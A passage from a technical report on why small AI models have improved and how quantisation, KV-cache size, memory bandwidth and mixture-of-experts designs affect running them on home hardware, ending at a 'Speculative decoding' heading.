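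Ord and Denain are mostly describing different buyers. Someone who always wants the best model faces the rising costs that concern Ord. *The Price of Progress* found that the cost of running the top-scoring model on its benchmarks rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year. Someone with a fixed task benefits from the falling prices Denain describes, a trend that Roodman's later study supports.

Progress also depends more on higher spending in some subjects than in others. In the MIT data, GPQA Diamond scores improved about half as fast with spending held constant as they did without that limit. On AIME the difference was small, and models costing $0.10 matched what $1.00 models had achieved about three months earlier.

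The evidence for Ord's broader prediction is weaker. He measured the benefit of longer reasoning on a single pair of models, and the OpenAI charts had no numbers on their horizontal axes. He also assumed that pre-training had stalled, but OpenAI's published losses have fallen quickly since early 2026. Developers may therefore be able to improve their models without making them reason for longer. He is still right that each long answer adds a new cost, whichever model a customer uses.

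### What cloud prices mean for a home machine

Only part of the fall in cloud prices carries over to a model run at home. Closed models can't be downloaded, so the fall in open-model prices, about 4.6-fold a year, is a better starting point. Some of that fall comes from cheaper data-centre chips, which don't help a home buyer whose graphics card has become more expensive.

Gundlach and colleagues divide the methods behind the remaining threefold gain from algorithms into those that reduce the active parameters needed for a given quality and those that reduce the cost of running each parameter. Models with fewer active parameters also run faster on a home machine. But some methods that reduce the cost per parameter need a steady stream of users, which a household doesn't have. One example is continuous batching, which adds new requests to a batch as others finish.

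A mixture-of-experts model with fewer active parameters may be cheap to run in the cloud but still too large for a gaming card, which must store the inactive parameters too. In the MIT data, such models had many of the lowest prices among open models at moderate and high cost, while dense models remained better value only at the lowest scores.

Long reasoning also makes a home user wait longer. An M4 Max can generate at most about 34 tokens per second with a 16-bit model that has 8 billion parameters. At that speed, a 500-token answer takes about 15 seconds. If the model writes 30 times as much before it finishes, the user waits more than seven minutes.

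## How small models come to match older large ones

Smaller models run faster, and they have become much better. In September 2023, an institute in Abu Dhabi released Falcon-180B, one of the largest open-weight models of its day. EXAONE 4.0 32B, released by the South Korean company LG in July 2025, has less than a fifth as many parameters but does far better in mathematics, science and coding.

LG trained EXAONE 4.0 32B with less computing than Falcon-180B required. Epoch AI's *training tokens per parameter*, a table of open models, lists 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP for EXAONE and 3.8 × 10²⁴ for Falcon. LG's model was much smaller and was trained on four times as much text. By then developers had also learned to choose better text, to train small models on the outputs of larger ones, and to train models to reason.

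### Longer training

With a fixed amount of computing, a developer can train a larger model on less text or a smaller one on more. Until 2022, most developers chose larger models and trained them on about 300 billion tokens. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models and found that model size and the amount of training text should grow in equal proportion. They tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed Gopher, which has four times as many parameters and took the same amount of computing to train. It also outperformed a model with 530 billion parameters.

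Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter became the usual rule for the cheapest training. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes, the figure comes from real training runs and doesn't follow exactly from the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted:

- loss = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and training tokens.

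The rule ignores the cost of using the model afterwards. By the FLOP rule for inference, a smaller model saves computing every time somebody uses it. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* compares two models that should reach the same loss by this formula and that each process 5 trillion tokens for users:

| | 30 billion parameters | 16.4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | 1.56 trillion tokens | 3.27 trillion tokens |
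| Training | 2.81 × 10²³ FLOP | 3.22 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Use | 3.00 × 10²³ FLOP | 1.64 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Total | 5.81 × 10²³ FLOP | 4.86 × 10²³ FLOP |

The smaller model takes more compute to train but 16% less overall. The compute it saves in use makes up for the extra training after about 1.5 trillion tokens. The saving in money is larger because chips generate text inefficiently. For the same quality and demand, the cheapest choice is a model with 8.6 billion parameters trained on 12.1 trillion tokens, which costs $4.5 million in total instead of $10.8 million.

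A developer that gives its model away doesn't pay for most of the model's use. It still has a reason to train a small model for longer, because many more people own a machine that can run a small model than one that can run a large model.

However, longer training can't fully make up for a model that is too small, because the formula's term for size doesn't depend on the amount of text. With the coefficients from the Chinchilla work, an 8-billion-parameter model would need about 60 trillion tokens to match Chinchilla's loss, over 40 times as many as Chinchilla used. A model with fewer than about 4 billion parameters could never match it without better data or methods.

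Even those figures are probably optimistic. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* tested the formula on 47 models with up to 6 billion parameters. Loss kept falling up to 10,000 tokens per parameter, a ratio only the smallest model reached, but more slowly than a formula based on shorter runs predicts.

Developers nevertheless now train models on far more data than the Chinchilla rule recommends. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, training tokens per active parameter in open models grew 3.1-fold a year between 2022 and August 2025. By then, recent models were at about 20 times the Chinchilla ratio. Meta's models with 65 to 70 billion parameters went from 22 tokens per parameter in February 2023 to 29 that July and 214 in April 2024.

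Part of the trend comes from the switch to mixture-of-experts models. Kimi K2, a Chinese model from July 2025, has 484 training tokens per active parameter but only about 16 per stored parameter, which is below the Chinchilla ratio. The clearest examples of long training are therefore dense models, such as Qwen2.5-32B, which Alibaba trained on 18 trillion tokens, or 554 per parameter. After three more years of growth at the same rate, a model of that size would need more than 500 trillion tokens, so developers would have to repeat text many times or generate more with AI models.

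### Learning from a larger model

Distillation trains a small model, the student, on the output of a larger one, the teacher. The usual steps are:

1. Collect prompts, such as mathematics problems with known answers.
2. Have the teacher answer them and save the answers, including the written reasoning.
3. Remove answers that are wrong or hard to read.
4. Train the student to predict the saved answers token by token, as in ordinary fine-tuning.

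If the developer has the teacher's weights, it can also save the probabilities the teacher gave to each possible next token and train the student to match them. The student learns more from each token this way, because the probabilities also show which other tokens would have been reasonable.

DeepSeek made its best-known small models by training them on saved answers from R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active. As *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes, DeepSeek fine-tuned existing models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on about 800,000 selected examples and did no reinforcement learning on these smaller models.

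The largest of these students has about a twentieth of R1's parameters but keeps most of its ability. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's paper on the model, reports that the 32-billion-parameter student scored 72.6% on the AIME mathematics competition, compared with 79.8% for R1. On GPQA Diamond, the test of PhD-level science, the student scored 62.1% and R1 scored 71.5%.

Small student models seem to need many examples. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) compares DeepSeek's students with models of the same size that other researchers fine-tuned on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples.

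| Student's parameters | MATH, 800,000 examples | MATH, 1,000 examples | GPQA, 800,000 examples | GPQA, 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 82% | 43% | 40% | 18% |
| 7 billion | 88% | 74% | 52% | 17% |
| 32 billion | 91% | 87% | 60% | 60% |

On these tests, a thousand examples were almost enough to train the 32-billion-parameter model to use knowledge from its earlier training. The smaller models gained far more from the larger set. The comparison exaggerates the effect somewhat, because DeepSeek's two smallest distilled models started from versions of Qwen that Alibaba had specialised in mathematics. The GPQA scores of 17% and 18% are also below the 25% expected from guessing, so those models probably often failed to give a usable answer.

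A developer could instead apply reinforcement learning directly to the small model. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) collects two comparisons. DeepSeek's distilled model averaged 71.6 across its benchmarks, and one trained only with reinforcement learning averaged 58.5. The gap was much smaller for a 24-billion-parameter model from the French developer Mistral, which scored 60.7 with distillation and 58.9 with reinforcement learning. The size of distillation's advantage depends on the teacher and on how well the developer does the reinforcement learning.

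A newer method avoids saved answers. The student writes its own answer, and the teacher's probabilities provide a score for every token:

- score = log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability).

Training then makes the tokens with high scores more likely. The student gets feedback on its own mistakes, which might never appear in a teacher's answers.

*Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested distillation on mathematics, using every teacher-student pairing of five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. With better teachers, the 7-billion-parameter student's best score rose from 72.7% to 81.9%. But the smallest student scored highest with a 3-billion-parameter teacher, at 40.8%, compared with 37.7% with the largest. Across all pairings, a larger teacher helped only until it was about as big as the student.

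Bao and colleagues also found that when the teacher and student were the same size, the student scored within half a point of what it would have reached through reinforcement learning. Their method therefore mostly transfers a skill that another model, of any size, has already learned. A small expert could even teach a larger student, and the student outperformed its teacher in every case.

### The dispute over American models

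Anyone with an account can collect a commercial model's answers, so a company can distil a rival's model without permission. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using their models' outputs to build competing models, although distillation is not in itself illegal.

In September 2026, The Next Web reported that three American security agencies had accused DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and three other Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique during talks in July. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have been catching up, but two people familiar with Chinese developers considered it only one of several reasons.

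DeepSeek's account of R1 shows why the question is hard to settle. The company says that it did not deliberately include text from OpenAI's models in the last stage of pre-training, but that the web pages it collected contained many answers from those models. It accepts that its base model may have learned from them indirectly.

The accusation is mainly about how Chinese companies built their large models. A company can train a small model using its own large model as the teacher, as DeepSeek did, so it doesn't need a rival's.

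### Better text and reinforcement learning

Filtering has made each training token more useful. In Patel and Han's experiment with small models, better datasets saved more computing than better model designs did. Developers can also use a model to write new training text, called synthetic data. Microsoft trained its small Phi models partly on synthetic exercises and textbook-style explanations. When a larger model writes the text, training a smaller one on it is a form of distillation.

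Outsiders often can't tell how much synthetic text a developer used to train a model. *Synthetic pretraining tracker* (Tramel, 2026) lists training data for the main open models released since January 2024, but the synthetic share is unknown even for some of the oldest entries. This makes the effect of synthetic text hard to separate from that of filtering or longer training.

Reinforcement learning needs no teacher for problems whose answers a program can check. DeepSeek's method has the model attempt each problem several times, rewards the correct attempts, and compares every attempt with the group:

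- advantage = (reward − group's average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards.

If 4 of 16 attempts are right and earn a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right attempt therefore gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the tokens of the right attempts more likely. If all 16 fail, the model has nothing to learn from, which is one reason the method works better on a model that is already fairly capable.

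DeepSeek trained one version, R1-Zero, with reinforcement learning without first showing it any worked solutions. It scored 77.9% on AIME. DeepSeek cautions that the method depends on reliable rewards, which are hard to define for tasks such as writing. The gains in small models are easiest to see in mathematics and coding.

### How fast ability per parameter grows

Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, estimate the combined effect of all these changes on base models, meaning models before any fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. They define a model's density as

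- density = effective parameters ÷ actual parameters,

where the effective parameters are how many a reference model would need to get the same benchmark scores. A model with 4 billion parameters that performs like a 12-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3.

Xiao and colleagues estimated a model's effective number of parameters by first training small reference models, with 5 million to 800 million parameters, and fitting a curve from size to loss. These models score no better than chance on many benchmarks, so the researchers used larger, well-trained models to fit a second curve from loss to benchmark score. They then worked backwards from a model's score to a loss, and from that loss to the size a reference model would need if trained on 1 trillion tokens.

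"Densing Law of LLMs", a 2024 paper, compares 29 open models on five benchmarks of knowledge, logic, mathematics and coding. It defines a model's density as the number of parameters a reference model would need to match its performance, divided by the number it actually has. Meta's first Llama, from February 2023, had a density below 0.1, and the best models of 2024 reached about 3. The highest density doubled about every 3.3 months, or roughly 12-fold a year.

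Over three years, that rate would produce a nearly 2,000-fold gain. A 7-billion-parameter model from 2026 would then match a 2023-style model with 13 trillion parameters, which is far larger than any model available to test the trend. The more familiar claim that a 7-billion-parameter model from 2026 matches a 70-billion-parameter model from 2023 requires density to double only every 11 months.

The method has several weaknesses, some of which Xiao and colleagues point out:

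- The trend follows only the record-holders, so a typical new model improves less.
- Data contamination raises a model's density without making it more useful.
- Some of the researchers work at ModelBest, which develops the MiniCPM models, and one of those is among the densest in the study.

Density also leaves out the cost of training. Xiao and colleagues attribute most of the increase in density to more and better training text, and note that Meta trained the first Llama on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion. Because the reference models assume 1 trillion tokens, a developer can raise a model's density by training it for longer. This helps someone running models on a 24 GB graphics card, but it is different from the algorithmic progress that makes training cheaper.

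The study also found that shrinking a model doesn't reliably make it denser. Developers had made several small Llama and Gemma models by distilling a larger one, sometimes after cutting parts out of it. Only Gemma-2-9B was denser than the larger model it came from. Xiao and colleagues suspect the others had too little training afterwards. These were general base models, so the result doesn't contradict the large gains in reasoning from training on R1's answers.

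### Facts that don't fit

A model can work out the answer to a mathematics problem, but it can reliably give the year a particular museum opened only if it has stored that fact. Every stored fact takes up some of the model's capacity. A model can store at most about 2 bits of facts per parameter, so one with 8 billion parameters can hold about 2 GB.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) measured models' factual knowledge with 1,400 questions, ranging from common knowledge to the work of little-known computer scientists. Among open models, each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points to the score. For mixture-of-experts models, the total number of parameters predicted the score better than the active number, so parameters that are not used for a given token still store facts. A desktop with a lot of slow memory therefore has an advantage over a gaming card for factual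 recall.

Li then tested whether newer models store more facts than older models of the same size, using 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026. If the densing law held for facts, scores should have risen by about 15 points a year. They rose by 1.6 points a year, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 4, which is consistent with no improvement.

Two features of the test may exaggerate this result. Li dropped questions that a smaller model in a reference group got right and a larger one got wrong, which favours size as the explanation. Newer models may also refuse more often when unsure, and a refusal scores the same as a wrong answer. In the Claude Opus series, whose later versions refuse far more often, the score fell from 73.5% to 61.9% over two releases. But neither effect seems big enough to hide a gain of 15 points a year.

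Longer reasoning is a poor substitute for stored facts. In Li's 30 comparisons of the same model with and without reasoning, reasoning raised the score by 2.3 points on average and gave no benefit on the most obscure questions. DeepSeek's post-training shows a similar pattern. R1 had a higher competitive programming rating than R1-Zero, 2,029 against 1,444, but both answered about 30% of SimpleQA's short factual questions correctly. A small model can make up for much of what it doesn't know by searching the web or a set of documents, as long as it finds the right page.

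### Long tasks and consistency

A small weakness on short questions can become a large one on a long task, where an early mistake may spoil everything after it. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 20 steps without a mistake 82% of the time. At 95% per step, the figure is 36%. These estimates are too pessimistic for tasks where the model can notice and correct its errors, but the compounding of errors explains how two models with similar benchmark scores can differ so much in practice.

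DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student model trailed the 32-billion-parameter one by more on AIME, whose problems usually need longer solutions, than on MATH. It scored 82% against 91% on MATH, and 40% against 83% on AIME. AIME has only 30 problems, so its scores are imprecise, and a competition problem is much shorter than a day's work on a large program. Denain's doubt that very small models can ever become good general agents is plausible, but these results don't settle the question.

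Small models are also less consistent and may solve a problem on one attempt but fail on the next, so trying several times helps. If a model has a 30% chance of solving a problem, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%. Ten attempts by a 7-billion-parameter model take about as much computation as one attempt of the same length by a 70-billion-parameter model.

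Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, calculated how a developer should train a model that will make many attempts at each problem. The best choice was a much smaller model trained on far more than Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter, and the small models they trained to test this outperformed Chinchilla-style ones. All their models had fewer than 1 billion parameters and did simple tasks, so the result may not hold for harder tasks. They also counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right, but a user still has to find the right one.

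## Fitting a model into a small machine and running it fast

LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B does better than models several times its size from two years earlier, but at 16 bits each, its parameters take 64 GB, twice the memory of an RTX 5090. Storing each parameter in about 4 bits lets such a model fit on a gaming card with little loss of quality. Its generation speed then depends mostly on how many bytes the card must read for each token.

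### How much memory a model needs

Epoch AI estimates the largest model that fits on a graphics card with a simple sum:

- memory = weights + KV cache + overhead.

Epoch AI assumes 0.54 bytes per parameter, a typical figure for 4-bit models. A GiB is about 7% more than a GB, so it counts a 24 GB card as 22.4 GiB. The KV cache takes 6.6 GiB for a text of about 8,000 tokens, and software overhead takes another 2 GiB. That leaves 13.8 GiB for weights, or 14.8 billion bytes, which at 0.54 bytes each is enough for about 27 billion parameters.

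Reasoning models can write 20,000 tokens before they finish an answer. Epoch AI puts the cache at 15 GiB for that length, which changes the sum a lot:

| Card | Left for weights, 8,000 tokens | Largest model | Left for weights, 20,000 tokens | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 GB | 13.8 GiB | 27 billion | 5.4 GiB | 11 billion |
| 32 GB | 21.2 GiB | about 40 billion | 12.8 GiB | 25 billion |

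Scaling the 6.6 GiB in proportion to the text would give 16.5 GiB instead of 15, and ceilings of 8 and 22 billion.

These ceilings are somewhat too low. Memory chips come in powers of two, so a card sold as 24 GB holds about 24 GiB, which is slightly more and leaves room for another 3 billion parameters. The size of the cache is a much bigger uncertainty, because many newer models need a far smaller one than Epoch AI assumes.

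### How quantisation works

Quantisation replaces each weight with a small whole number. Kurt (2026), in *Which Quantization Should I Use?*, describes the formats in llama.cpp, a popular program for running models at home. One of the simplest 4-bit formats works roughly like this:

1. Split the weights into blocks of 32.
2. Choose a scale for each block, so that its largest weight fits in the range from −8 to 7.
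3. Divide each weight by the scale and round to the nearest whole number.
4. Store the 32 whole numbers, at 4 bits each, and the scale.

To use the model, the program multiplies each whole number by its block's scale. If the scale takes 16 bits, a block of 32 four-bit numbers needs 32 × 4 + 16 = 144 bits, or 4.5 bits per weight.

Suppose the largest weight in a block is 0.70 and the scale is 0.1. Dividing a weight of −0.31 by the scale gives −3.1, which rounds to −3. The program later restores the weight as −0.30, an error of 0.01. No weight in the block can be off by more than 0.05.

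Now suppose the same block also contains a weight of 2.80. The scale has to rise to 0.4, and every other weight suffers:

| Original weight | Restored with scale 0.1 | Restored with scale 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| −0.31 | −0.30 | −0.40 |
| 0.12 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.04 | 0 | 0 |

When a block of weights shares one scale, a single outlying value makes the rounding coarser for the whole block. Smaller blocks confine this effect to fewer weights, but they require more scales, which take up memory. Newer llama.cpp formats group small blocks into larger ones of 256 weights and quantise the scales too.

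The step between neighbouring values is about 2a ÷ (2^b − 1), where a is the largest weight in the block and b is the number of bits. At 4 bits the steps are 17 times as wide as at 8 bits. At 2 bits they are 5 times as wide as at 4 bits, and each weight can take only four values.

Calibrated methods run sample text through the model to find which rounding errors matter. GPTQ rounds a layer's weights a few at a time and adjusts the ones it hasn't rounded yet to cancel the error in the layer's output. AWQ finds the inputs that tend to be large, since errors in their weights do the most harm. It scales those weights up before rounding and scales the inputs down to match. Other methods rotate the numbers before rounding, which mixes each outlier with many ordinary values so that none stands out.

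Calibration can make a large difference at 4 bits. *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (Lian, Krichene and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, on six reasoning benchmarks. Simple rounding lowered its average score from 72.5% to 61.2%, but it scored 71.6% with GPTQ and 73.2% with AWQ. On the larger Qwen3-30B, simple rounding did no measurable harm. Most of these benchmarks had only 100 questions, so differences of a point or two are not meaningful, but an 11-point drop is unlikely to be chance.

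### Quality at 8, 4 and 3 bits

Kurt compared 13 llama.cpp formats on Llama-3.1-8B, using five benchmarks of mathematics, knowledge, common sense, truthfulness and instruction following. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested DeepSeek's distilled reasoning models on harder problems in mathematics, science and coding. The table gives the average score for the best method or format at each size, except for Kurt's 4-bit figure, which is for the common Q4_K_M format.

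| Model | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (Kurt) | 69.5 | 69.4 | 69.2 | 68.8 |
| DeepSeek distilled, 1.5 billion (Liu and colleagues) | 48.7 | 49.7 | 47.4 | 38.1 |
| DeepSeek distilled, 32 billion (Liu and colleagues) | 74.5 | 75.1 | 73.7 | 71.3 |

Where an 8-bit score is higher than the 16-bit one, the difference is probably noise. At 4 bits, scores drop only slightly for all three models, and Kurt's file shrinks from 15 GiB to 4.6 GiB. Below 4 bits, the choice of format matters more. Kurt's most compact 3-bit format scored 65.5 on average, and its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 78% to 68%.

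Low-precision weights reduce accuracy more in small models and on difficult tasks. The way a model learned to reason may also matter. On AIME problems, DeepSeek's distilled 32-billion-parameter model lost 10 points with 3-bit weights, while QwQ-32B, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning, lost 15. This compares only two models, so the difference could have another cause.

*Towards Green AI* (2026) likewise found 8-bit models reliable, while the loss at 4 bits varied with the method, the task and the size of the model. But more bits don't guarantee a better result. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-70B was 95.3% accurate at 16 bits, 92.1% at 4 bits and only 65.1% at 8 bits. DeepSeek's distilled Llama model of the same size fell from 94.8% at 16 bits to 11.2% at 8 bits. Since 8-bit steps are much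 finer than 4-bit ones, that particular 8-bit method is probably at fault. Some 8-bit methods also round the numbers passed between layers, which contain large outliers. Users should therefore test the exact file they intend to run.

In the same study, the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B lost one point at 4 bits, and its memory use fell from 61.8 GB to 20.5 GB.

### Two bits per weight

Without further training, most models deteriorate badly at around 2 bits. *GEMQ* (2026) gives more bits to the most important experts in a mixture-of-experts model. With this method, DeepSeek-V2-Lite's average score fell from 64.2 at 16 bits to 60.7 at 2.5 bits and 47.3 at 1.5 bits. *D²Quant* (2026) raised the average accuracy of the dense Llama-3.1-8B at 2 bits to 51%, from 44% with GPTQ, but that is still a poor score.

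Methods for storing model weights at very low precision are improving. *ProQuant* (2026) reports average scores of 67.3 and 60.9 for two Qwen mixture-of-experts models at 1.5 bits per expert weight, where earlier methods did far worse.

Nvidia got much better results by training the model after quantising it. *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 74 billion parameters, 9 billion of them active. Nvidia shrank it from 148 GB to 22 GB by storing the experts at about 2.06 bits per weight and the more sensitive parts at 4.5 bits or more. Nvidia then used distillation to train the quantised model on 26 billion tokens to give the same probabilities as the 16-bit version.

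| Benchmark | Nemotron, 16 bits | Nemotron, about 2 bits | Qwen3.6 35B-A3B, 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 88.8 | 86.4 | 83.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 53.9 | 51.0 | 44.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (hard academic questions) | 28.7 | 25.3 | 19.6 |
| AA-Omniscience (factual accuracy) | 21.8 | 16.9 | 19.5 |

These are Nvidia's own results. The 2-bit model keeps most of its ability in science and command-line work but loses more than a fifth of its factual accuracy and ends up below Qwen3.6, a model with half as many parameters. This pattern makes sense, because a network that can hold about 2 bits of facts per parameter should have little room to spare when each parameter is only 2 bits long.

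A home user can download the finished model but couldn't easily make one. By the FLOP rule, training 9 billion active parameters on 26 billion tokens takes 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP. An RTX 4090 would need over four months to do this, even if the model fitted in its memory during training.

### A larger model or more bits

With a fixed amount of memory, a user can run a small model at high precision or a larger one at low precision. The larger model usually performs better, at least down to 4 bits. Liu and colleagues found that 32-billion-parameter models at 3 bits used about as much memory as a 7-billion-parameter model at 16 bits, around 14.5 GB, but scored about 17 points higher on a coding benchmark.

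*Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models* (Ayadi, Daróczi and colleagues, 2026) compared Llama models with 1 to 70 billion parameters by their total number of bits. Accuracy rose steadily with the total. Reliability, which here means how well a model's uncertainty separates its right answers from its wrong ones, was highest for medium-sized models at 4 bits per parameter, so 4 bits gave the best trade-off between reliability and memory.

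Nvidia argues for using a bigger network at 2 bits instead of a smaller one at 4. The two positions are compatible, because Ayadi and colleagues tested methods that quantise a finished model without retraining it, while Nvidia retrained its model after quantising it. Most models available for download haven't been retrained this way, so 4 bits is the safer choice for them.

### Shrinking the KV cache

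For every token, each attention layer calculates a key and a value, which are lists of numbers that later tokens use to find and read the relevant earlier text. Keeping them in the KV cache saves the model from recalculating them for each new token. The memory they take is

- bytes per token = 2 × attention layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number.

An attention layer has several parallel units called heads. In older models, each head has its own keys and values, while in many newer ones several heads share a set. Qwen2.5-32B has 64 layers with 40 heads each, but only 8 sets of keys and values per layer, with 128 numbers in each key and value. With each number stored in 8 bits, the keys and values for a text of 8,192 tokens take 1 GiB, instead of the 5 GiB they would take without sharing.

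This is much less than the 6.6 GiB in Epoch AI's calculation. With 16.1 GiB of weights and 2 GiB of overhead, the model needs about 19 GiB and fits on a 24 GB card, even though it exceeds the 27-billion-parameter ceiling. It still fits at 20,000 tokens, when the cache takes about 2.4 GiB.

Some newer designs use attention in only a few layers. Nemotron 3.5 Bolt has 8 attention layers and 40 Mamba layers, which summarise earlier text in a block of numbers that stays the same size as the text grows. Nvidia estimates that the model's 8-bit cache takes 0.54 GB for 131,072 tokens, or about 4 KB per token. Epoch AI's assumption implies about 200 times as much.

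A program can also quantise the cache. According to *Kitty* (2025), storing each value in 4 bits instead of 16 barely lowered the average scores of two models with about 8 billion parameters, while using 2 bits lowered them by 15 and 10 points. Going from 8 bits to 4 would halve Epoch AI's 15 GiB cache for a 20,000-token answer and raise the size of the largest model that fits on the 24 GB card from 11 to 26 billion parameters.

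Outliers cause trouble here too. *MixKVQ* (2025) shows that a few positions in the keys have much larger errors than the rest at 2 bits. Errors also build up from layer to layer and token to token, and one wrong value can spoil a long chain of reasoning. The choice of method can matter even at 4 bits. In Liu and colleagues' tests, a rotation method called QuaRot lowered the 32-billion-parameter model's score by only 0.1 points on average but lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's from 63% to 6%. The smaller model has unusually large outliers in its keys and values, and its score fell by less than 2 points with a method that handles them separately.

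### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

Once a model fits, computing speed limits how fast it reads a prompt, and memory bandwidth limits how fast it writes. The waiting time before the first word is roughly

- time = prompt tokens × 2 × active parameters ÷ useful computing speed.

Processing an 8,000-token prompt with a dense 32-billion-parameter model takes 5.1 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. An RTX 4090 running at half its peak speed takes about 6 seconds, and a machine that manages 10 trillion useful FLOP per second takes 51 seconds. For a model with 3 billion active parameters, the times fall to about 0.6 and 5 seconds.

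Quantisation shrinks the weights but not the amount of arithmetic, so it speeds up text generation much more than prompt processing. In Kurt's tests on a server's CPUs, the 16-bit Llama model processed 80 prompt tokens per second and generated 2.8. The Q4_K_M version processed 88 and generated 5.1. The most compact 3-bit version generated 9.9 tokens per second but processed only 57, probably because the CPU has to do extra work to unpack the weights.

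### The bandwidth ceiling

When bandwidth is the limit, Erdil's formula for the time per token also gives the highest possible writing speed for one user:

- tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token.

At 0.54 bytes per parameter, a dense model with 32 billion parameters reads 17.3 GB for each token, while a mixture-of-experts model with 3 billion active parameters reads 1.6 GB. *NVIDIA DGX Spark vs Apple Silicon* (Aleinikov, 2026) gives a bandwidth of 273 GB per second for Nvidia's DGX Spark. For a high-end phone, 77 GB per second is a reasonable assumption, based on memory that makes 9.6 billion transfers a second over a 64-bit connection.

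| Machine | Bandwidth | 32 billion, dense | 3 billion active |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 | 1,790 GB/s | 104 tokens/s | 1,105 tokens/s |
| Mac Studio M5 Ultra | 1,200 GB/s | 69 tokens/s | 741 tokens/s |
| DGX Spark | 273 GB/s | 16 tokens/s | 169 tokens/s |
| Phone | 77 GB/s | 4 tokens/s | 48 tokens/s |

The phone's figures are theoretical for both models. The phone has far too little memory for the dense model, and a mixture-of-experts model with 3 billion active parameters may store 30 billion or more in total. A dense model with 3 billion parameters could fit and would have the same ceiling of 48 tokens per second.

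Long texts lower these ceilings because the chip must also read the KV cache to generate each token. For Qwen2.5-32B with an 8-bit cache, 20,000 tokens of text add 2.6 GB to each read, which lowers the RTX 5090's ceiling from 104 to 90 tokens per second.

Real machines reach roughly half to two-thirds of the ceiling. Voltgrid News' *Qwen3.8 27B Under $6,000* (2026) collects tests that the hardware-testing site StorageReview ran on a dense 27-billion-parameter model in the Q4_K_M format. Kurt's file sizes imply that this format takes about 0.61 bytes per parameter, so the machine reads about 16.5 GB per token.

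| Machine | Bandwidth | Ceiling | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dell desktop with Nvidia's GB10 chip | 273 GB/s | 17 tokens/s | 11.0 tokens/s |
| Corsair desktop with an Intel graphics card | 608 GB/s | 37 tokens/s | 19.8 tokens/s |

The Corsair has 2.2 times the bandwidth but is only 1.8 times as fast. The two machines used different operating systems and graphics software, which may explain much of the shortfall. Models with few active parameters have very high speed ceilings, but these are harder to approach because the fixed work for each token, such as starting each calculation on the graphics chip, takes a larger share of the time.

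### Quantised models may write more

A model that produces each token faster may not save time if it needs more tokens to reach an answer. Lian and colleagues found that the better 4-bit methods made Qwen3-4B's reasoning 5% to 12% longer on average, while simple rounding made it 43% longer. At 3 bits, the AWQ method nearly quadrupled the length. On one set of reasoning puzzles, the 4-bit model took 292 seconds and the 16-bit model took 285, even though the 4-bit model produced each token faster.

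Liu and colleagues found no such increase at 4 bits, but they agree that lower precision can lengthen answers, especially for small models. Part of the disagreement may come from how each study selected tokens. Lian and colleagues always took the most likely next token, which can make a model repeat itself, while Liu and colleagues sampled among likely tokens. Either way, the increase at 4 bits is small with a good quantization method, but at 3 bits it can cancel the whole gain in speed.

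### Trading memory for speed with mixture of experts

In a mixture-of-experts model, many layers contain a large set of small networks, called experts, and a router that chooses a few of them for each token. Nemotron 3.5 Bolt has 240 to 496 experts in each such layer and uses 9 of them per token, plus a shared expert that handles every token.

The machine has to keep all the experts in memory, because the next token may use any of them. A model with 30 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active for each token, therefore takes as much memory as a dense 30-billion-parameter model. Its maximum speed is about ten times as high, but it is usually less capable.

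This suits desktops with shared memory, which have plenty of capacity but modest bandwidth. On a DGX Spark, a dense 32-billion-parameter model would generate at most 16 tokens per second, which is slow for reasoning models. A gaming card has high bandwidth but little memory, so its owner may prefer a dense model that makes good use of that memory.

The gain in practice is smaller than tenfold. In Nvidia's tests on a laptop with its RTX Spark chip, Qwen3.6 35B-A3B, which has 3 billion active parameters, generated 97 tokens per second, compared with 28 for the dense Qwen3.8 27B. Replaying a set of recorded agent tasks took 454 seconds with the first model and 1,043 with the second. The second took only 2.3 times as long because agents also spend time processing long prompts.

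### Speculative decoding

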